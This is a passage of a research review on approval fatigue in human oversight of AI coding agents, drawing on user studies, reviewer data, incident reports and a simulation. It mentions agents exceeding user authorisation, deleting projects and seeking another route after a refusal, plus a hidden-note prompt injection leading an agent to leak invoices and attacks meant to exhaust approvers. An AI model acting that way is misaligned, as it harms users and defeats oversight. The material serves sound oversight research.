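Approval requests are easier to study than shareholder disclosures, because software can record each request and the user's answer. With disclosures, researchers can only infer from share prices whether investors noticed a new warning in an annual report. The first published figures on approvals, both from Anthropic, were high. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, the company gave a figure of 97 per cent and suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex.

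### What an approval rate can show

If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 990 are harmless and ten are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses the ten and approves 99 per cent. Someone who refuses 30 at random without reading any has a lower approval rate, 97 per cent, but will probably approve all ten dangerous requests.

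You can't tell these two people apart without knowing which requests were dangerous, and in ordinary use nobody has labelled them. A refusal doesn't always mean the user spotted a danger either, because they may just want the agent to do the job another way.

The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they wanted. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated either figure, so they may not be comparable.

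### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's August announcement also reported an experiment that avoids this problem by planting a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

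The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
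| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. If each of them had also reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers did worse in longer sessions, which is consistent with approval fatigue. They missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The number of requests in a session can therefore account for only about 12 of those 95 percentage points. However, some testers may have been habituated before they started, after clicking through thousands of requests at work.

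The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result in the same post that made auto mode the default. The post does not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless requests the testers refused, and a reviewer who refuses everything catches every danger. In March the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions taken from Anthropic employees' own work, which partly answers the question of harmless refusals for the classifier. There is no equivalent figure for the testers.

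The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Approving a command that deletes a folder in someone else's test environment doesn't harm the tester, so it is less reckless than approving the same command on a laptop full of unsaved work. But knowing that someone was watching may have made the testers more careful. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic did not report whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous request either. If the vendor always planted it after half an hour, testers who approved everything instantly would have seen more requests by then than testers who read each one, so the group with 50 or more earlier requests would contain more of the hasty people. Their 5 per cent would then partly reflect that existing haste rather than the effect of the earlier requests.

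The classifier's 89 per cent can be checked against an earlier test. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed about nine, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent, a range that includes the 11 per cent miss rate from August. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so at least some people at Anthropic were reading their requests. The company conceded in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

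People did much better in a smaller experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. The participants refused about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the tasks and approved 94 per cent of the necessary ones.

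Participants' approval of unrequested actions depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted approving the phone call as an error because the task had not asked for it, but this is hardly rubber-stamping, since many people would welcome the call.

The comparison with 13.6 per cent is loose, but the conditions were clearly easier than those Anthropic's testers faced. There were only 18 requests, each described its effect in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among perhaps dozens of good ones.

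### Rejected plans and standing permissions

Claude Code can ask users to approve a plan of work as well as single requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single requests. The company takes this as a sign that they look at plans more carefully.

They probably do, but a plan is also easier to disagree with. Rejecting one may only mean that the user would rather start with the login page or use a different library. A user could therefore read plans and single requests with equal care and still reject far more of the plans. The gap in rejection rates does rule out that users approve whatever appears on the screen.

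Many users have stopped some approval requests from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that pre-approves shell commands. Anthropic found that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. If the last two figures are shares of all active command-line users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

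For example, someone tired of approving `python check_prices.py` might add a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`, which would also allow a Python program that deletes the project. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command. The share of users with a pre-approval rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62 per cent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the setting that bypasses permissions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

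These users aren't rubber-stamping, because they have no requests to approve. They decided in advance not to check each action, and some may have had a good reason, such as running the agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Their choices also affect the 97 per cent figure, which covers only the requests that still appear.

The motive is clearer in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026). Of 16 people screened for an experiment on permissions, three said they read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that people sometimes save a permission without considering it.

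### Reviewers who come back for months

Code review shows what happens over months instead of a single session. When a coding agent finishes a change to a shared project, it submits a pull request, and a person reviews the code before it becomes part of the project. Unlike with an approval request, the work already exists and the reviewer can read it line by line, but the reviewer still has to decide repeatedly whether to trust an agent.

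In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from five coding agents in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, which gave 11,429 reviews, and compared everyone's earliest reviews with their latest.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
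|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers varied a good deal around the average. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and the rest did not change.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Pull requests did not get smaller, so the rise in approvals wasn't due to reviewers having less to read. Approval rose with a person's experience, and the calendar date explained little beyond that. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient towards everybody. In January 2025 they approved 38 per cent of human pull requests and 31 per cent of agents', but by June they approved agents' pull requests more often than human ones, by about ten percentage points.

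Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for why some reviewers became more approving. They may have learned from experience that the code was good, they may have eventually approved code to clear a growing backlog, or they may have begun reviewing less carefully. The researchers favour the third explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would find fewer mistakes, and so would also approve more and comment less. The companies updated their agents during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could be due to a longer queue, slower reading, or agents submitting work at different times of day.

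A follow-up in September makes habituation a less certain explanation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 10,104 comments by the same 400 reviewers. The comments stayed about 17 or 18 words long, and they were as varied, as technical and as likely to ask for something specific at the end as at the beginning. The researchers had expected tired reviewers to write vaguer comments. Individual reviewers' styles did change, but in different directions.

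So reviewers left fewer comments, and those were about as good as before. A reviewer who had stopped reading would probably not keep naming the right file and suggesting a fix. But a reviewer could read a third of the pull requests properly, approve the rest unread, and leave much the same comments. The two papers also use the same data, so the second can't independently confirm the rise in approvals.

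### When users approve the damage

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or being vulnerable to attacks that would do so. The reports covered 13 agent programs. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

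They found that the user's review of requests had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave too little information to judge. A few involved both problems. User review was seldom the only cause. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed to 218.

One of the 31 reports involved the command `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine because many Python projects use it for installation, but like `npm test` it runs whatever code the project's file contains, so reading the request more carefully doesn't help. The same is true of `cargo build`, which builds programs written in the Rust language. In an example from the researchers, `cargo build` runs a hidden script from outside code that the project relies on. The script copies the user's login key, and the approval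 request doesn't show this.

Long commands show everything but are still hard to follow. The researchers reproduce a request from Codex to replace one word in a file. The command checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, changes the text and then searches for the result, effectively all on one line. The request included an option to stop asking about that kind of edit in future.

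Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. The accident reports show that users did allow everything and that harm followed, but they are much weaker evidence about why users did so. People tend to write a post when an agent has wiped their files, not when they have read a request, thought it looked odd and refused it. The reports therefore can't show how often approval goes wrong, or how often careful reading prevents harm.

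In one account, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had a reason to give the permission, but it was still in place after the cleanup.

### What developers report about themselves

Researchers asked practitioners directly in two studies in autumn 2026. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents at work, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

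Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar. Another reads and approves each request by hand, and called it exhausting.

In the same survey, about 77 per cent said they check requests more carefully if the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so if the request is unexpected. If those answers describe what people do, participants in the tester study should have slowed down at the single dangerous command planted among routine ones, but most didn't. The survey respondents may have been describing their intentions, or developers may be more careful at work than testers are in somebody else's project.

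Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services.

Reviewing code carefully made little difference to how carefully developers approved their agents' actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

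Seventy per cent of people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, against 43 per cent of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. They made this adjustment because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review.

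Wu and colleagues point out that approving without close review is not always a mistake, since some actions are familiar or low-risk. Both surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and both recruited volunteers, who may have stronger views than most.

Their explanations are more tentative than their findings. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers suffer from approval fatigue, reviewing less closely as the number of requests in a session grows, but they leave this for future research and their survey did not test it. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines instead of a real preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for next time. This is a sensible reading of their interviews, but they did not observe anyone approving requests.

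### Fatigue, trust, hurry or unreadable requests

Four explanations fit much of this evidence. The person may be tired of requests, may have learned that the agent is reliable, may be in a hurry, or may be unable to tell from the request what will happen.

Fatigue and trust are the hardest to separate because both grow with use. A user who stops reading after 50 harmless requests might be worn out, or might have reasonably concluded that the agent is usually safe. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to check. Catching one dangerous request then takes about five and a half hours of reading. That is too long if the damage is a file the user can restore in a minute, but well worth it if the damage is to the customer database. Trust based on evidence should make people relax about mistakes that are easy to undo and stay alert to serious ones.

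The surveys give mixed support. Developers say they are more careful about deletions and passwords, which fits, but the higher rate of unreviewed approvals in safety-critical work doesn't, unless those developers have other protections that the survey missed. Checking whether people catch more after a day away from the agent would be a more direct test. If they do, they were probably tired, since a day off gives them no reason to trust the agent less. None of these studies tried it.

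The evidence that people approve requests carelessly when rushed is mostly anecdotal. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another said they approve requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Hurry could also explain why misses were so common early in the tester study, since people can be impatient from the start. But none of these experiments gave some people more time than others.

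The evidence on unreadable requests is better. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by a note hidden in a supplier's document, the agent copies the full invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

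Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
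| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The participants had only 12 decisions to make, so they had little time to get tired, yet they approved more than half of the unsafe actions when the request was a short description. They approved substantially fewer when shown more information. The difference between the log and the arranged version is less certain and could be chance. Each group had only 20 people, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

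Ordinary requests are closer to the top of the table than the bottom. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. But unreadable requests don't fully explain why people approve unsafe actions. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved most of the commands, even though Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions even when they had the fullest information.

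The explanations also reinforce one another, because a user who can understand every request may not have the patience to read them all. At 16 seconds each, 200 requests a day take about 54 minutes, and at 39 seconds they take more than two hours.

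## Do over-disclosure and approval fatigue work the same way?

Marshall's warning resembles the complaints about AI agents. But a shareholder who skips page 40 of a disclosure and a programmer who clicks "Yes" forty times may be making different mistakes, and a fix for one mistake might not prevent the other.

### Where the two situations differ

| | Company disclosure | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
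| Who decides what to raise | Management and its lawyers | The agent's maker, through rules that the user can loosen |
| What the sender gains by raising more | Protection from lawsuits | Fewer unauthorised accidents, but more annoyed customers |
| How it arrives | One long document | Short interruptions during other work |
| What happens if the recipient ignores it | Usually nothing | The agent waits, but a careless "Yes" lets it act |
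| Who else can read it | Analysts, fund managers, journalists | Usually nobody, unless a classifier also checks it |
| What a court can do | Award money, or stop a vote beforehand | At most award money after the damage |

Management and the makers of AI agents have nearly opposite incentives. Management can easily add a paragraph to a disclosure, and shareholders can't switch it off. An agent's maker loses customers if it wastes their time, and those customers can turn off approval requests, as about half of Claude Code's command-line users had done for some commands. Too many requests can therefore lead users to remove the check altogether, whereas too much disclosure leaves a document unread.

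Outsiders may also gain from a flood of requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire out the person approving an agent's actions or show them a harmless-looking summary. Such an attacker resembles a board that hopes shareholders will overlook its adviser's fee, except that the attacker has no connection to the agent's maker or user.

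What happens when people do nothing matters even more. An investor who never opens the annual report keeps the same shares. Ignoring an approval request is also safe, because the agent waits, but the work stops until the user answers. The user therefore has a reason to answer quickly, and the quickest answer that restarts the work is "Yes". A shareholder who votes for a merger without reading about it makes a similar mistake, but that is one vote among many, while the user's click alone decides whether the agent goes ahead. Even if the user clicks "No", Salerno and colleagues note that agents by design look for another path, so the same deletion could come back as a different command.

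Analysts read disclosures for small investors, but a programmer approving an agent's request has no equivalent help unless software reviews the request too. Finally, money is a reasonable remedy for a shareholder who sold too cheaply, since money is what they lost, but a poor one for a deleted database with no backup.

### Two ways to miss something

Search cost is the time and effort it takes to find an important item in a long text. It rises with length, and a good index or search box reduces it. Search cost applies in full to someone reading their first annual report.

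Habituation works differently, because it depends on what the person has already seen. Even if the important item is alone on the screen, the person responds to it as they did to the last fifty items. An index doesn't help with that, but a rest might, and so might a signal that looks different from the others.

Most of the evidence on habituation comes from computer warnings, which researchers have studied for much longer than AI agents. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation in the brain and then in behaviour. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, including 40 different security warnings shown four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed,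 for example with a red background or a zoom effect.

Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell as warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week, though less for the warnings that changed. The researchers showed 20 new images a day, which let them separate the effect of repetition from ordinary tiredness.

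Seeing 160 warnings a day in a scanner is unlike normal use, so the second experiment took place on participants' own phones. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and warned that they could lose course credit if they installed too many of these apps.

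Students rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start and 64 per cent after three weeks. The rate fell to 55 per cent among students whose warnings always looked the same, compared with 76 per cent among those whose warnings kept changing.

This decline happened with fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than many coding agents produce. More than a third of the warnings were risky, so the students weren't looking for a rare event. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, which would be trust more than habituation. But a new colour or animation made them more careful even though it gave them no information about danger, which is hard to explain if they were only estimating the risk sensibly.

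Students' odds of rejecting a risky app also roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, though the statistical evidence was modest. People who return to an agent after a day off may likewise be more likely to reject its risky requests.

### Permissions and browser warnings

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that listed an app's permissions before installation. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions. According to slides by Egelman (2012), who worked on the study, 42 per cent of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

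Habituation is only one explanation for this. The researchers observed each person only once, so they couldn't see whether attention declined, and someone who never noticed the screen can hardly have become used to its meaning. The study is better evidence that people may not read a list even when it is short and appears as they are deciding.

People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Chrome and Firefox data to study how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. Some warned about websites that spread malicious software or tried to steal passwords. Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a website's identity.

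| Warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Password theft | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unconfirmed identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. The warnings about malicious software and password theft were almost never false alarms, and they filled the whole page. SSL warnings are often false alarms, because a badly configured website can trigger one. Chrome also repeated the SSL warning at every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's decision unless they unticked a box. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one such site but visits another nine times. This person would continue past half of the warnings they saw in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome, for the same behaviour.

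The researchers found some signs of fatigue within Chrome's SSL warnings. The most common type made up 56 per cent of these warnings, and users continued past 82 per cent of them, about half within 1.7 seconds. They continued past 57 per cent of the rarer expired-certificate warnings, half within 2.7 seconds. The difference fits habituation, but an expired certificate may also be more surprising, since it can appear on a site that worked the day before.

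Technical skill didn't seem to help. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, continued past 35 per cent of the password-theft warnings, compared with 9 per cent on Windows, even though Linux gives no protection against this kind of theft. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a rough sign of skill and didn't test whether it is one, but the gap is discouraging for coding agents, whose users are mostly programmers.

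Approval requests are much more like SSL warnings than malware warnings, because most of them are false alarms.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be unsafe, for instance because two drugs interact badly. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled earlier studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of drug-interaction alerts. Their review is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

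Many overrides are correct. A doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

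Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied why clinicians ignore alerts. They used the records of 112 clinicians, who received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, as well as drug alerts. Clinicians did not accept new reminders less often as the months passed, as they would have if habituation was to blame, at least for the six new reminders that had enough data. But for each additional reminder per patient visit, they were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient.

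Many alerts at once seem to do harm even if each is fairly new, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. This is closer to Marshall's avalanche than to a smoke alarm that people have learned to ignore. However, Ancker and colleagues didn't assign clinicians to different numbers of reminders. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, but busy visits may differ in other ways.

### A lawsuit on page 43 and a deletion after forty commands

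Suppose a company adds one sentence about a new lawsuit on page 43 of its eighty pages of risk factors. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, a careful reader needs two hours and forty minutes to read them all. Most of the difficulty is in finding the new sentence, and software that marks changed sentences would largely solve that.

Habituation plays some part here too, since someone who found nothing new in last year's section may not open this year's, and a copy with the changes marked won't help if they never look at it. Share prices react late to changed filings, which fits both explanations.

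Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder after forty requests to list files and run tests. The command is alone in the approval box, so the user doesn't have to search for it, but they miss it because the box looks like the previous forty. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people dismissed the same message repeatedly before its content changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. Anthropic's paid testers refused a similar share of dangerous commands, 13.6 per cent, but the tasks were different and the match is probably a coincidence.

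A user who has seen an agent complete forty safe test runs can reasonably expect the next one to be safe, but has learned almost nothing about deletions, having seen none. People seem to carry the habit of approving over to new kinds of request anyway. In another experiment that Vance and colleagues review, participants remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to notifications unrelated to security can spread to security warnings. In its experiments, the effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or had to be answered in a different way.

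The two cases therefore need different remedies. Cutting the risk factors from eighty pages to ten would help the investor only if the sentence about the lawsuit stayed in. A longer or more detailed question might not help the programmer if it appeared in the same box with the same "Yes" button.

Some approval requests combine both problems. A single line of code may contain a deletion between two harmless steps, so the user has to find the deletion and also resist the habit of clicking "approve".

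### The same ten actions under "might" and "would"

An example helps to compare the Court's two tests. A programmer asks an agent to fix the order search on an online shop and lets it edit files freely. Besides its edits, the agent takes ten actions. It reads three code files and a settings file that contains a password, and runs the tests three times. It also installs a package (a bundle of other people's code), pushes its changes to a shared branch, where colleagues will pick them up, and deletes a database that appears unused.

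Under a "might" test, the agent asks whenever a reasonable user might consider the action important. It asks ten times, because reading a file might expose a secret and running a test might do something unexpected. A lenient reading could exempt the three code files, but "might" covers even remote possibilities, as Judge Friendly complained.

Under a "would" test, the agent asks for approval only if a reasonable user is substantially likely to consider the action important. The agent can judge this by weighing probability against magnitude, as the Court did in *Basic*. Suppose a request takes 20 seconds to check, and a reasonable user wants to see it if the average loss from not checking is greater than the value of those 20 seconds.

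| Action | Times | Chance of harm | Hours lost if harmful | Average loss each time | "Might" requests | "Would" requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a code file | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.4 seconds | 3 | 0 |
| Read the settings file | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 72 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Run the tests | 3 | 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 1.8 seconds | 3 | 0 |
| Install a package | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 2.4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
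| Push to a shared branch | 1 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 2.4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Delete a database | 1 | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | | | 10 | 4 |

The "might" test produces ten requests and the "would" test four. The six extra requests take two minutes to check and prevent an average loss of about six and a half seconds, so they are not worth making even if they have no effect on the user's attention. If they also make the user one percentage point less likely to catch a wrongful deletion, the user loses another three minutes on average.

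The number of requests also depends on what the user already knows, just as materiality depends on the "total mix" of information under the Court's test. If the programmer's instructions named the package and told the agent to push the result, asking about those two actions would add little, and the "would" test would leave two requests. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules, Claude Code in Manual mode would probably ask six times, or four if the user chose "don't ask again" at the first test run. Codex's standard preset would probably ask three times if the database was on another machine. Neither would normally ask about the settings file.

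The weak point is classifying the actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends judging each action by whether the user can undo it and how much damage it could do, and warns that the result depends on the accuracy of the classification. If the settings file points the tests at the shop's live database, and the tests begin by emptying it, running them would be the most harmful action of the session. Under the "would" test, the agent wouldn't ask for approval because running tests is exempt. Under the "might" test, it would ask, but the user would see only `npm test`, so the extra request probably wouldn't save the database.

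### What carries over from the Court's argument

Marshall's last premise, that a flood of trivia doesn't help people decide, is better supported for approval requests than for the shareholder disclosures he was writing about. In experiments on warnings, people ignored dangers they had recently noticed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes nearly the same argument as Marshall, but about agents, using a thought experiment in which a reviewer who gets five requests a day catches more than one who gets five hundred.

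His premises about managers don't apply well to agents. Agents ask too often mostly because their software can't distinguish harmless commands from harmful ones, not because anyone fears a lawsuit, and raising a legal threshold wouldn't make the software better at distinguishing them.

The "would" test is still a better guide than "might", but the Court could leave it vague because a jury would apply it later to facts already known, whereas an agent has to apply it in advance. Marshall's footnote about control helps with doubtful cases. Doubt about National's control didn't excuse leaving out obviously important facts, and an agent that can't tell whether a database is live should likewise treat its doubt as a reason to ask.

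Whether asking for approval shifts blame to the user is a harder question. Once a company has warned that a fire at its only factory could ruin it, an investor who buys the shares and loses money in such a fire will struggle to blame the company. The maker of an agent could make a similar argument about a user who clicked "Yes". That seems fair if the user was told that the agent would delete the live orders database and that no backup existed, but much less fair if the user saw only `python3 setup.py`. Courts don't let a company rely on a disclosure that a reasonable reader would have missed, and the same rule would suit approval requests whose effects are hidden.

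Approval of even a clear request is weaker evidence of consent if the maker knows that many users click through by reflex. The customers whose orders were in the database did not approve anything.

If a click did shift the blame, each approval request would protect the agent's maker from a claim at little cost, just as disclosing an extra risk factor protects a company. Makers would then have the motive that Marshall attributed to managers, which is the part of his argument that otherwise fits agents worst.

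## Can asking for approval less often make an agent safer?

If approval fatigue makes people worse at spotting danger, an agent that asks less often could be safer, provided it still asks about the actions that matter. How much safer depends on how fast people's attention falls as requests increase and on how many dangerous actions the agent takes without asking.

### A user who tires after 25 requests

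Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and a software filter lets some run and asks the user to approve the rest. As in the earlier calculation, the share of dangerous actions the user catches is the share the filter sends to the user times the user's average reliability, meaning the chance that they refuse a dangerous action when asked about it. This time, reliability depends on how many requests came before.

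In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan assumes that a user's reliability follows a simple curve. The user makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th, where it stays. If the agent asks about all 100 actions and danger is equally likely at any point, the user catches 56 per cent of it.

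| Requests | Average reliability | Share of all dangerous actions caught here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 100% | 25.0% |
| 26 to 65 | 59% | 23.6% |
| 66 to 100 | 20% | 7.0% |
| All 100 | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Now suppose a filter sends the user only 30 of the 100 actions for approval, and these include 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. The user's reliability is still 90 per cent at the last request and averages 99 per cent, so the user catches 0.90 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, of the dangerous actions. If ten of the 100 actions were dangerous, one would run unseen and the user would stop almost all of the other nine. If asked about all 100, the same user would stop five or six of the ten.

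The filter has to pass on only 56 per cent of the dangerous actions to do as well as asking about everything, because 0.56 × 0.99 is about the share of dangerous actions caught when the agent asks every time.

But asking less often helps only if the filter is better than chance at picking out dangerous actions, and the more requests it sends, the better it has to be. Thirty actions picked at random would include only about 30 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the user would catch about 30 per cent. On this curve the user's reliability never reaches zero, so even at the hundredth request the user has some chance of catching a dangerous action.

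| Requests sent | User's average reliability | Caught if the filter picks at random | Share of dangerous actions the filter must pass on to match asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 25% | 56% |
| 50 | 87% | 44% | 64% |
| 75 | 67% | 51% | 82% |
| 100 | 56% | 56% | 100% |

Whether the filter helps also depends on when the dangerous action comes. Agents may do their riskiest work at the end of a job, when they publish the result or delete what they think is left over. If the dangerous action is the last of the 100, a user who has answered every request has a 20 per cent chance of stopping it, compared with 81 per cent if the filter sends only 30. If it is among the first 25, a user who sees every request is certain to stop it, so the filter's only effect is to miss some dangerous actions.

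The model also leaves out users who get fed up and allow everything, as users did in many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. If one user in four did that, users asked about everything would catch 42 per cent of the danger on average instead of 56.

### Turan's simulation

Turan applied his curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. He labelled them himself, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. He deliberately chose hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming.

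Fixed rules gave each clear case a risk score, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated user. Turan varied the threshold and recorded how many of the dangerous actions ran, either because the filter allowed them or because the tired user approved them.

| Requests before the user starts to tire | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when the agent asks about everything |
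|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Because of fatigue, the simulated user did best with fewer requests than the maximum in all three cases. When Turan left fatigue out and treated letting a "block" action run as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

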